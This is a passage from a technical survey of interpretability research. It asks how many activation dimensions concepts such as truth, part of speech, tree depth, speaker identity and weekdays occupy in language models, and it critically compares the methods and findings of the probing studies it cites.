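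An advantage of linear and quadratic probes over sparse ones is that an invertible change of coordinates does not affect what they can express. Lee and Kondor prove that, among families of probes that form a finite-dimensional linear space of continuous functions, only the polynomials up to some fixed degree have this property. When they restricted a quadratic probe to 50 terms and changed the coordinates but kept the same terms, its predictions became far worse than always guessing the average. A test for a second dimension that compares a linear probe with a quadratic one therefore does not depend on the choice of axes, unlike a test that uses a coordinate budget.

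### Truth in affirmative and negated statements

The usual argument that truth has more than one dimension comes from negation. Levinstein and Herrmann found that classifiers for truth may fail on negated statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) later explained such failures in *Truth is Universal* with a two-dimensional subspace that separates true from false statements. The models they studied include Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B.

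Suppose being true shifts an affirmative statement such as "Paris is in France" by (1, 1.5), and a negated one such as "Paris is not in Australia" by (1, −1.5). A probe fitted to affirmative statements may score each statement by taking the dot product of its activation with (1, 1.5). Truth then raises the score of an affirmative statement by 1 × 1 + 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.25. It changes the score of a negated one by 1 × 1 − 1.5 × 1.5 = −1.25, so the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. A probe that uses only the first coordinate works for both kinds. The first coordinate is the general truth direction, and the second is a polarity direction, along which the effect of truth reverses when the statement is negated.

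One direction is therefore enough to read truth from both affirmative and negated statements, but describing how truth shifts the activations takes two. This is consistent with the limit of K − 1 directions because, in an even mixture of the two kinds of statement, the shifts along the second coordinate cancel on average. Removing only the first coordinate thus prevents any linear probe trained on the mixture from reading truth, though a probe trained only on affirmative statements could still read it from the second coordinate.

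*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) confirmed the reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. A general direction computed from both kinds had an AUC of 0.954 on the negated ones. The shifts for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine similarity of −0.415, close to the −0.38 in the example above.

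The polarity direction may matter only in part of the network. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) repeated the test at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models. In layers 4 to 10 of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, probes fitted to affirmative statements about cities almost always scored false negated statements above true ones (AUC near 0). From the middle layers on, such probes worked on both affirmative and negated statements. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transition in the model's processing. A concept's number of dimensions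 can thus change from layer to layer.

Vicidomini also tested how well a single direction separates true statements from false ones in 14 models from six families, using 250 pairs of affirmative statements, one true and one false. This direction is the top singular vector of the differences between the two activation vectors in each pair, which is the direction along which the sum of the squared differences is largest. The full probe's AUC was higher than the single direction's in every model, with gaps ranging from 0.007 in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B to 0.150 in one of IBM's Granite models. Vicidomini reads this gap as a measure of dimensionality and argues that, within a family, it shrinks as models' factual knowledge increases.

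But the full probe is again a single direction, so the gap measures how much the top singular vector underperforms a better one. The link between the gap and knowledge is also weak. Of the four families with more than one model in the study, the Llama models fit the claim and the Qwen models mostly do. The two Gemma models contradict it, since the gap was 0.007 in the one that knew slightly fewer facts and 0.098 in the other. The gap was also slightly larger in the Granite model that knew more.

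The gap grew to 0.203 in Qwen2.5-1.5B when the pairs came from two different datasets. Vicidomini takes this as a sign that the truth direction varies with the material. It may, but a single direction could still serve both datasets, since the full probe had an AUC of 0.841 on the mixture, almost as high as the 0.854 it had on one of them alone. The top singular vector can miss such a direction because it depends on squared differences, which add up even along a direction where truth raises the reading in half of the pairs and lowers it in the other half. This happened when Vicidomini mixed affirmative and negated pairs. The top singular vector had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the polarity direction and only 0.157 with the general truth direction.

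### Testing one direction across contexts

Negation suggests a stronger test of dimensionality than adding components on one dataset. A researcher can fit a direction in one context and check whether it works in another. The contexts can differ in dataset, phrasing, prompt or stage of training. If a concept is one direction, the shift it causes should point the same way in every context.

That is a stricter requirement than having one probe that works everywhere. Suppose a concept shifts activations by four times the noise in each of several contexts, but in perpendicular directions. A probe fitted to one context has an AUC of 0.998 there and 0.5 elsewhere. A probe along the sum of the shifts works in every context, but its AUC falls as the number of contexts grows, from 0.92 with four to 0.76 with sixteen. A probe trained on a mixture of contexts can therefore succeed even when the concept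 occupies many dimensions. Testing the probe on a context absent from its training data is more informative.

Cho and colleagues ran both kinds of test for correctness, with probes on five PLS components. Probes fitted to TruthfulQA alone had an average AUC between 0.39 and 0.66 on the science, fact-checking and common-sense questions, though probes fitted to each of those datasets did much better. When they trained on several datasets and tested on one they had left out, the average rose from 0.66 to 0.905 in Qwen2-7B and from 0.39 to 0.81 in Mistral-7B. Perpendicular shifts could not produce this, so the datasets must share part of a direction in these models. In the three GPT-2 models, the average rose by at most 0.052. Poulis and colleagues cite a similar finding from *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Truthfulness probes trained on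 one task failed on new ones, but training on more than 40 datasets improved them.

Using more components can make a probe transfer less well to new datasets. In Qwen2-7B, a probe trained on TruthfulQA with all 3,584 coordinates had an AUC of 0.50 on the science questions, no better than guessing, while one with five PLS components had an AUC of 0.64. The full probe had apparently learned features that predict correctness only in TruthfulQA. The best number of components in a sweep could therefore depend on whether the probes are scored on the original dataset or a new one.

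How well a truth probe transfers depends on the task. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that a direction fitted to sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUC of 0.96 on statements about which country a city is in, including negated ones. Such different kinds of statement are unlikely to share a direction by accident. But a probe fitted to statements that count how many of two listed cities are in a country had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe fitted to the longer lists reached 0.82.

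Changing the prompt can also rotate the direction. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement about a city, the fitted direction became almost perpendicular to the one fitted without it. Nabi found a smaller rotation after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. The directions separating reasoning from recall before and after this training had an average cosine similarity of 0.45, and a newly fitted probe still had an AUC of 1.00.

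The old direction can still work at an angle of this size. If the two classes are ten standard deviations apart along the new direction and the noise is the same in all directions, they are 4.5 standard deviations apart along the old one, which gives an AUC above 0.999. Scoring the old probe on the new activations is a more direct test than measuring the angle.

Failed transfer does not prove that a concept has several dimensions, either. The first probe may have learned something that merely accompanies the concept in one dataset, as a probe for gender can pick up on whether a text is French. To distinguish this from a concept with several dimensions, one can measure how the concept shifts activations in each context, with other properties balanced, and count how many independent directions the shifts span. Comparing estimates from two halves of the same data shows how much of the difference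 between shifts is random error. Mueller and colleagues' grammar would allow this test for tense, since it can vary tense within each of the 24 combinations of voice, sentiment and domain.

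## Subspace probes on concepts with many values

A label with more than two values can need several directions even within a single context. Take the four domains in Mueller and colleagues' grammar, and suppose that a model keeps them all equally far apart. Measured from their common centre, the average activation vectors could be:

| Domain | Average activation |
|---|---|
| News | (1, 1, 1) |
| Science | (1, −1, −1) |
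| Fantasy | (−1, 1, −1) |
| Other | (−1, −1, 1) |

These are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, which doesn't fit in a plane. Each yes-or-no question still takes only one direction. For example, the dot product with (1, −1, −1) is 3 for science and −1 for every other domain, so a threshold of 1 separates science from the rest. The directions for the four questions add up to zero and span three dimensions. Mueller and colleagues scored each domain as a separate yes-or-no label, so their curves cannot show whether the domain as a whole takes three dimensions.

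Three is the most that a linear readout of four values can use, but it may get by with fewer. Scale the tetrahedron so that any two domains are a distance D apart, and add noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. With the best choice of directions, a probe names the right domain this often:

| Directions | D = 7 | D = 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 98% |
| 2 | 98.7% | over 99.9% |
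| 3 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

One direction can be enough to separate the four domains because they fall at different points along it, and the probe can assign an interval to each. A researcher who accepts a loss of five percentage points would report two dimensions for D = 7 and one for D = 14, although the four domain averages span three dimensions in both cases.

The values may also be arranged more simply than a tetrahedron. If neutral sentiment lies midway between positive and negative, all three values are on one line. Values on a circle span only two dimensions, no matter how many there are.

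### What a large probe can memorise

Early work on this question mostly used part of speech, with 45 tags such as "plural noun". A linear readout of 45 tags can use up to 44 directions. Before counting them, one has to rule out that the probe has memorised each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

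They probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with linear probes and with small neural networks:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, any rank | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gets 93% on meaningless labels, so its high score on real tags is little evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Limiting the linear probe to rank 10 lowers its accuracy by only 0.2 points on the real tags, compared with 7 points on the random ones. Ten directions are thus nearly as good as 44 for this task. However, Hewitt and Liang tried only ranks of 2, 4, 10 and 45, and picked 10 by hand because it combined high accuracy with high selectivity.

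### The smallest subspace for part of speech

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, looked for the smallest number of directions needed to predict a label. They trained a projection onto r directions together with a small neural network that predicts the label from the r resulting numbers. They tried every r from 1 to 32, then repeatedly doubled it. For each layer, they recorded the smallest r that gave an accuracy within five percentage points of the best. Because the network can draw curved boundaries, this method can find a subspace that contains the information even if a linear probe could not read it.

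They applied it to ELMo (d = 1,024) and BERT (d = 768). Besides part of speech, they used two tasks about dependency trees, in which each word of a sentence hangs from another. In "the dog barks", for instance, "dog" hangs from "barks" as its subject. Across all the layers they tested, the smallest ranks were:

| Task | Real labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 4–10 | 26–256 |
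| Type of link between two words (45 types) | 3–6 | 24–512 |
| Which word a given word hangs from | 11–21 | 7–23 |

Probes need far more directions to predict the random labels in the first two rows than the real ones, so the low ranks reflect how these models represent grammar. The control in the third row is less useful because it assigns each word one of only three rules, such as "always attach to the first word", which Hernandez and Andreas suspect is too easy.

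The exact numbers depend heavily on the threshold. Accuracy is measured over words, not tags, so a probe could get every rare tag wrong and still pass if those tags make up less than 5% of the words. The threshold also varies by layer. BERT's input embeddings need four directions and its eighth layer needs seven, but the four reach 81% accuracy and the seven reach 88%. A layer with less information about a concept has a lower threshold, so it can seem to store the concept more compactly. The use of a nonlinear network matters less, since linear probes did only slightly worse, both at the same ranks and without a rank limit.

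In many layers, Hernandez and Andreas found smaller subspaces inside the one for part of speech. One is enough to tell four kinds of noun apart and another to tell six kinds of verb apart, each with roughly half the rank of the whole. They found no such subspace for nouns in BERT's input embeddings or its first and fourth layers. The number of dimensions therefore depends on which tags are being distinguished. The full set needs 4–10 directions, and the verb tags alone need fewer.

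### Directions compared with coordinates

A probe needs many more dimensions when it has to use individual coordinates instead of arbitrary directions. Hernandez and Andreas took a trained probe with ten directions and removed BERT's coordinates from its input one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered accuracy least. For part of speech, they could reduce the input to 512 of the 768 coordinates in every layer before accuracy fell by more than five points. Information that fits in at most ten directions thus takes up more than half of the coordinates. They note that 512 is an upper bound, because removing coordinates one by one can miss a smaller set that works. They also did not retrain the probe after each removal, which makes the bound looser.

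Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, started with no coordinates, added them one at a time, and arrived at a much smaller number. Their probe describes the activations for each value of an attribute, such as past tense, as a bell-shaped distribution with its own centre and spread. Deleting coordinates from this description gives the probe for the remaining ones. With a neural network as the probe, choosing 50 of 768 coordinates this way would mean training about 38,000 networks for every attribute.

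The probes covered 36 languages and attributes such as tense, number and gender. On average, they needed about 35 coordinates of multilingual BERT to reach a reasonable score, and adding more helped little. For English, just two coordinates largely separate the present tense from the past.

The difference between 35 and 512 comes largely from the method and the labels. Tense and number have a handful of values instead of 45, and a probe that adapts as coordinates are added needs fewer of them than a fixed probe from which coordinates are removed. The estimated information also sometimes fell as coordinates were added, partly because real activations do not form bell-shaped clouds. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore report the best score reached so far at each subset size, which makes the curves flatter because they can level off but never decline.

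They also applied the method to fastText, an older set of word vectors, where about 10 coordinates were enough. They conclude that fastText concentrates grammatical information more than BERT does. But some of the gap may arise because fastText vectors are shorter. They have 300 entries, so 10 coordinates are 3.3% of the vector, and the same share of BERT's 768 entries would be about 26.

### Depth and distance in a sentence

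Some concepts have many ordered values, such as the depth of a word in its dependency tree, which is the number of links between the word and the top of the tree. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020) probed BERT-large (d = 1,024) for this depth in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*. Their probe rotates the activation vector, multiplies each entry by a weight, and predicts the depth as the squared length of the result. The probe's rank is the number of nonzero weights. A second probe predicts the number of links between two words from the squared distance between their transformed vectors.

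Adding a penalty on the weights pushes more of them to zero. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and true values as the penalty increases:

| Penalty | Depth: directions | Depth: correlation | Distance: directions | Distance: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 137 | 0.858 | 189 | 0.842 |
| 0.005 | 26 | 0.856 | 76 | 0.835 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.832 | 21 | 0.784 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.822 | 14 | 0.746 |

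For depth, a single direction keeps 96% of the correlation that 137 directions achieve. The number of dimensions reported for depth could be 137, 26, two or one, depending on the penalty. Even without a penalty, a word's position in the sentence took only 20 directions, and its depth in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, took 19. With a penalty, the count for position fell to three directions with a correlation of 0.981, so 20 was not a minimum either.

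Reducing a probe's rank hurts its predictions of distance more than its predictions of depth, for a geometric reason. Suppose five words attach directly to a verb in a parse tree. Each is one link from the verb and two links from each of the others. For squared distances to match these numbers exactly, the lines from the verb to the five words must be at right angles to one another, which takes five directions. Depth is one number per word, so one direction can be enough however many levels the tree has. The number of directions needed here depends much more on how the values relate to one another than on how many there are.

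As a control, Limisiewicz and Mareček trained the same probes on randomly generated trees. Without a penalty, the depth probe used 259 directions and had a correlation of only 0.13, even on the sentences it was trained on. So a probe can use many directions even when there is no concept to find.

### Part of speech over the course of training

Some studies set the number of directions in advance. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) studied when a model learns a concept. One of their concepts was part of speech, with 16 tags, in Pythia-410M (d = 1,024). They trained a linear probe, subtracted the mean of its 16 weight vectors from each vector, and used the 15-dimensional span of the results as the concept's subspace. The dimension is the number of tags minus one, so it would have been 15 for any model.

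At 19 points during training, they measured how strongly the model's prediction error depends on this subspace. The error's gradient shows how the error would change if the activation vector moved slightly in any direction. They calculated the share of the squared gradient that lies in the subspace, compared it with the share expected for a random subspace of the same rank, and subtracted the result for a control task with random tags. They call this quantity Concept Energy.

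To check whether the choice of 15 mattered, they repeated the measurement with only the leading directions of the probe:

| Directions | Correlation with the curve for 15 directions | Main peak at the same point in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 42% of curves |
| 4 | 0.93 | 81% |
| 8 | 0.96 | 98% |
| 12 | 0.97 | 94% |

The curves for the smaller subspaces must partly agree with the full curve, because those subspaces lie inside the larger one. If the 15 directions varied independently and by equal amounts during training, the expected correlation with the full curve would be √(k/15) for k directions, or 0.26 for one and 0.52 for four. The measured values are far higher. Either the directions rise and fall together during training or the leading ones account for most of the total, and Wang and colleagues find that the leading ones have more energy. Noise partly explains the lower correlation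 for one direction, since they calculate that chance fluctuations are 3.9 times as large with one direction as with 15.

Four directions show nearly the same timing of learning as 15, but they may not be enough to tell the 16 tags apart. Testing that would require measuring probe accuracy across a range of dimensions, as Hernandez and Andreas did.

### Hierarchies of places, people and organisms

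A much larger figure comes from Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They report that models with hidden sizes between about 3,000 and 5,000 encode concept hierarchies in 150 to 250 dimensions. A hierarchy here is a chain such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia. They used five domains (locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics) and treated each level separately. For the step from cities to countries, the method works like this:

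1. Estimate a matrix W that describes how a small change in the city's activation vector at one layer changes the country's vector at a later layer. They average this over eight examples.
2. Invert W approximately, using only its k strongest directions.
3. Send the vectors for each country back through the inverse and average them, which gives one concept vector per country.
4. Assign a new city to the country whose concept vector has the largest dot product with the city's activation vector.

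The rank they report is k in the second step. They chose it to maximise the average of the fourth step's accuracy and their success rate at changing the model's answer with the concept vectors.

For most of the levels, the number of labels cannot explain a best rank this high. The data for Llama-3.1-8B contain 5 continents, 22 regions and 168 countries. A linear readout needs at most 4 directions to choose among the continents and at most 21 to choose among the regions. Across the five domains, only the countries and one level of research topics have more than 50 categories.

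The method of inversion offers a better explanation. Inverting a matrix means dividing by the strength of each of its directions. If W shrinks one direction to a hundredth of its size, the inverse multiplies any error along it by a hundred. Scores will therefore fall once k includes weak directions, even if those directions contain information about the country. If k is too small, the inverse leaves out directions that form part of some concept vectors. Scores peak at the k that best balances these two errors on average across levels and domains. The concept of a continent or a country may occupy far fewer dimensions than that.

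The best rank also seems to increase with hidden size:

| Model | Hidden size | Chosen rank | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 128 | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 160 | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 192 | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 256 | 5.0% |

Four models are too few to establish a rule, but the hierarchies are nearly the same for all of them, so the labels alone would not produce this increase. Hierarchy in general also has no single subspace of this size. Sakata and colleagues found that subspaces for different domains overlap much less than those within a domain, although the concept vectors form similar shapes in each domain.

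### Speech sounds and speakers

All of these searches test whether a subspace is large enough to read a concept from, but not whether the rest of the activation vector would do just as well. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) measures both. Retention is a probe's accuracy inside the subspace, and leakage is its accuracy on what remains after removing the subspace. A subspace contains a concept if retention is high and leakage is low.

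They studied HuBERT, a speech model with a hidden size of 768, and two concepts: which of 39 phones (speech sounds) a moment of audio belongs to, and which of 40 people is speaking. They set the size of each subspace to the number of values. One set of recordings served to find the subspace, a second to train the probes, and a third to test them. The phones were the same in all three sets, but none of the speakers in the first set appeared in the other two. The accuracies were:

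| Subspace | Phones: retention | Phones: leakage | Speakers: retention | Speakers: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 57.9% | 87.6% | 7.5% | 77.4% |
| Weights of a linear probe | 87.0% | 85.6% | 47.3% | 63.0% |
| LEACE | 82.6% | 29.6% | 48.9% | 54.4% |

With the whole vector, a probe gets 87.8% for phones and 79.9% for speakers. Always guessing the most common value gives 7.8% and 2.7%.

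For phones, the conclusion depends on the estimator. The weights of a linear probe give a subspace that retains almost all the phone information, yet a new probe does nearly as well when that subspace is removed. LEACE, the erasure method of Belrose and colleagues, finds a subspace of similar size that retains a little less but leaves far less in the remaining activations. A rank sweep that checks only retention could have selected either one. Even random directions reach 57.9%, so fairly high accuracy from a small subspace is weak evidence on its own. The LEACE result is better evidence that HuBERT keeps phones in a compact subspace, though a leakage of 29.6% is still well above chance. LEACE's guarantee against linear probes covers only the data used to fit it, not new recordings.

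For speakers, no method found a good subspace of 40 dimensions. Naowarat and colleagues then fitted LEACE to recordings of 1,172 speakers and let the subspace grow:

| Directions | Retention | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9% | 39.7% |
| 100 | 70.2% | 23.8% |
| 200 | 73.8% | 15.4% |
| 300 | 75.6% | 11.3% |
| 500 | 77.4% | 6.9% |
| 700 | 79.0% | 3.7% |

By the five-point rule of Hernandez and Andreas, speaker identity would have about 300 dimensions. With a tolerance of ten points, it would have about 100. Leakage keeps falling up to 700 dimensions, but by then the subspace also contains most of the information about phones. A probe for phones has an error rate of 89% in the 40-dimensional speaker subspace and 14% in the 700-dimensional one, close to the 12% for the whole vector.

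The contrast between phones and speakers comes partly from how they were tested. A language has a fixed set of phones, whereas the number of possible speakers is unlimited, and each new voice may differ from the earlier ones in a new direction. When Naowarat and colleagues found the subspace from the same 40 speakers they tested it on, 40 directions captured speaker identity almost perfectly. HuBERT can therefore represent any particular group of 40 speakers compactly, but a subspace that works for new speakers has to be much larger. Phones could be tested the same way by finding a subspace from 30 of them and checking whether it distinguishes the other nine.

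## Circles and curves found in activations

Researchers can also study how many directions a concept takes up by looking at the shape its activations form, a method that does not depend on a probe's budget. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such shapes systematically in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, the retitled version of the paper on circles in GPT-2-small. They first had to define "multi-dimensional feature", since any two unrelated features could otherwise be paired and called a two-dimensional feature.

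### When a feature counts as multi-dimensional

In their definition, a feature is a function f that maps each input on which it is active to a list of numbers. One can rotate and shift this list, then split it into two parts, a and b. The feature is separable if some rotation and shift make a and b statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). It is a mixture if some rotation and shift make b zero for one group of inputs, while the remaining inputs fall in a different region. Both kinds are reducible. A feature is irreducible, and therefore truly multi-dimensional, if no rotation and shift make it separable or a mixture.

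Engels and colleagues suggest latitude and longitude as an example of a separable feature, because the two are independent parts of a location. Dog breeds form a mixture if each breed has its own direction, since a text about a poodle activates only the poodle direction. Days of the week on a circle are neither separable nor a mixture, because a day's position along one axis restricts its position along the other, and there is no direction along which most of the days have a value of zero.

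Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b),

where I is the mutual information, the amount that knowing a reveals about b, and the minimum is over all rotations. A value near zero means that the feature is close to separable. The ε-mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max P(|v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²]),

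where the maximum is over all directions v and offsets c. It is the largest share of inputs that fit into a narrow band across the feature's space. The number ε, which they set to 0.1, fixes the width of the band relative to the typical size of v · f + c. A high value means that the feature is close to a mixture.

Seven dog breeds with perpendicular directions have a mixture index of 86%, because the other six breeds have a value of zero along the poodle direction. For seven equally common days spaced evenly around a circle, the index is 29%, because no narrow band across the circle contains more than two of them. The separability index of the seven days is 1.95 bits even at the best rotation, compared with 0 for two independent coordinates.

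### The search in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

An SAE could rebuild a circle from two features, but both would have to be active on nearly every input, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Engels and colleagues argue that the SAE will instead learn many features with similar directions, each active on part of the circle. When they trained an SAE with ten features on an artificial circle, the features did spread out around it. This suggested a way to search:

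1. Group the SAE features whose directions have a high cosine similarity.
2. Rebuild the activations from one group at a time, leaving out inputs that activate none of its features.
3. Apply PCA to the rebuilt activations and examine the planes formed by neighbouring components, either by eye or with the two indices.

In GPT-2-small, they sorted about 25,000 features from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly 500 by hand. Three clusters contained clear circles, for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. When they ranked all 1,000 clusters by S × (1 − M), the days came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. A different combination of the indices ranked the months 105th. In Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 of 2,700 clusters and again found circles for days and months, but nothing else that was clearly irreducible. The seasons also fell on Mistral's month circle,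 with "winter" between December and January.

The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured intensity, which changed the radius of the circle, so Engels and colleagues describe the whole shape as a cone.

### Whether the models calculate with the circle

A circle could be present in the activations without affecting what the model does. To test this, Engels and colleagues gave three models calendar problems such as "Two days from Monday is":

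| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
| Guessing | 7 of 49 | 12 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing. In the other two models, Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the token for the starting day or month. They fitted a linear map from the five leading principal components to a circle, moved the activation to another day's position on that circle, and set everything else in the vector to its average over all prompts. After this change, only the plane of the circle carried information about the day to the later layers.

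In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector, especially for weekdays. In layer 8 of Mistral, the logit of the new answer was on average 2.58 above that of the old one. With the plane from the SAE cluster, the lead was 2.01. The SAE plane also worked two layers earlier, with a lead of 2.32, whereas the plane fitted to layer 8 had no effect there. They also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, and concluded that Mistral encodes the day in the angle. These experiments are good evidence that the plane is enough to specify the day. They do not test whether a single direction would also have worked, because they compare the plane only with larger parts of the activation.

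Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B solves such problems by adding ordinary numbers rather than by rotating around the circle. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8, then converts 14 to February. The addition happens in layer 18 at the last token, but a circle for the answer does not reliably appear there until layers 22 to 25.

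To test this account, Feucht and colleagues copied part of the activation from one kind of problem to another. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across all copies from months to addition, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. In layer 18, 28 neurons do most of the computation, and removing them lowered the accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

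The sum also has a multi-dimensional representation. Feucht and colleagues could read it as waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each wave needs a sine and a cosine, except the wave with period 2, whose sine is zero for every whole number, so the six waves together span 11 dimensions. The interventions by Engels and colleagues are compatible with this account, since changing the day at its own token changes one of the numbers the model later adds.

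### What a linear readout can get from a circle

If the seven days of the week are placed at equal angles on a circle of radius 1, a linear readout with Tuesday's position as its weights gives 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, −0.22 for Sunday and Thursday, and −0.90 for Friday and Saturday. A threshold of 0.81 separates Tuesday from the rest. The readouts for the other days work the same way, and all seven weight vectors lie in the same plane.

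Other properties of the day can't be read linearly from this plane. A straight line cuts a circle into two arcs, so a linear readout with a threshold can separate only consecutive days from the rest. It can pick out the weekend, but not the pair Monday and Thursday. A weighted sum also can't recover the day's number from 1 to 7. The best one accounts for only 66% of the variance, because Sunday is next to Monday on the circle even though their numbers are furthest apart.

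A loop can make more questions readable by bending into further dimensions. The first two coordinates of each day are a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle per week. Adding a cosine and a sine with two cycles per week, and rescaling to length 1, gives a loop that spans four dimensions. One number still fixes a position on it, so the shape remains one-dimensional. The table shows how well a day's own readout then separates it from the others:

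| Cycles per week | Dimensions spanned | Reading for the day itself | Highest reading for another day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 1 | −0.17 |

The larger gap lets the readout tolerate more noise. With four dimensions a readout can also pick out Monday and Thursday together, and with six it can pick out any set of days. Using more dimensions than a concept's shape requires can therefore help a network. Olah, in his note for Anthropic, suspected that networks use extra dimensions because they keep nearby values distinguishable. He warned that when a shape looks clean in the leading principal components, the remaining components may be essential to the geometry rather than just noise. A clear circle in two components therefore doesn't prove that the concept is confined to a plane.

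### Curves and sheets in several dimensions

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, gives a general account of this. A representation manifold is the curve, loop or sheet that the activations trace as a continuous concept changes value. If z is the value, such as a year, Modell writes its contribution to the activation vector as

φ(z) = f₁(z)u₁ + … + f_d(z)u_d,

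where each u is a fixed vector and each f is a function of the value. A readout with weights w then gives

w · φ(z) = (w · u₁)f₁(z) + … + (w · u_d)f_d(z).

A linear readout can therefore recover every weighted sum of f₁ to f_d and no other function of z. For the days in a plane, f₁ and f₂ are one cosine and one sine.

An ordinary probe predicts a label the researcher has chosen, such as the year. Modell's method instead finds the function of the year that a weighted sum of the activations predicts best, then the best-predicted function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Regressing the activations on these functions gives the vectors u.

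Modell applied this to the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and to the names of 17,381 US places. In layer 16 of Llama 2-7b, the most readable function of the release date was almost exactly the year itself. Other functions were also readable, and combinations of the first five roughly separated the decades. On titles not used for fitting, the readouts explained 34% to 44% of the variance in these combinations.

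For places, Modell examined 32 functions and found combinations that singled out many individual states. If Llama 2-7b stored locations as a flat map, a linear readout could recover only weighted sums of latitude and longitude, and no threshold on such a sum can separate Colorado from all the states around it. The sheet of location representations must therefore bend through many more than two dimensions. The model does not represent location as just latitude and longitude, though they are a good illustration of a separable feature in principle.

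The method gives no sharp count of dimensions, because the functions become harder to predict gradually. It also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the text. Release dates may violate this assumption, since genres and media changed over the decades. Some of the functions could therefore partly reflect genre. However, the curve influences the model's output. When Modell added the vector for a target year to the activation of a title, Llama 2-7b became more likely to give a release date near that year. This worked in the first half of the layers but had no effect by layer 20.

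### Linear concepts on the tangent plane

*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a geometric way to separate linear concepts from curved ones. The method uses the activation manifold, the set of all activation vectors that occur in practice. The tangent space at each point contains the directions in which an activation can move slightly without leaving the manifold.

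Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum of concept directions with positive strengths. Making a concept slightly stronger gives another possible activation, so the concept's direction lies in the tangent space of the set of possible activations. But a point on a circle of fixed size can move only along the circle, at right angles to the radius. Projecting an activation onto its own tangent space should therefore keep the linear concepts and remove the curved ones.

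Suppose the first two coordinates hold a day on a circle of radius 1, and the third holds the strength of sentiment. For h = (1, 0, 2), the tangent directions are (0, 1, 0), along the circle, and (0, 0, 1), towards stronger sentiment. The projection of h onto the tangent space is (0, 0, 2), which contains only the sentiment, and the remainder is (1, 0, 0), which contains only the day.

Mackey and colleagues tested the idea on a small network with a hidden size of 16. They trained it to add numbers modulo 53, so that 52 + 1 gives 0, and to reproduce a list of eight other numbers. The network represented the sums on two circles, which span four dimensions, and the list in eight other dimensions. Keeping only the tangent part left reproduction of the list nearly perfect but made addition no better than chance. Keeping only the remainder preserved addition but badly damaged reproduction of the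 list. An SAE trained on this network used 22 features for the circles, again far more than their rank of four.

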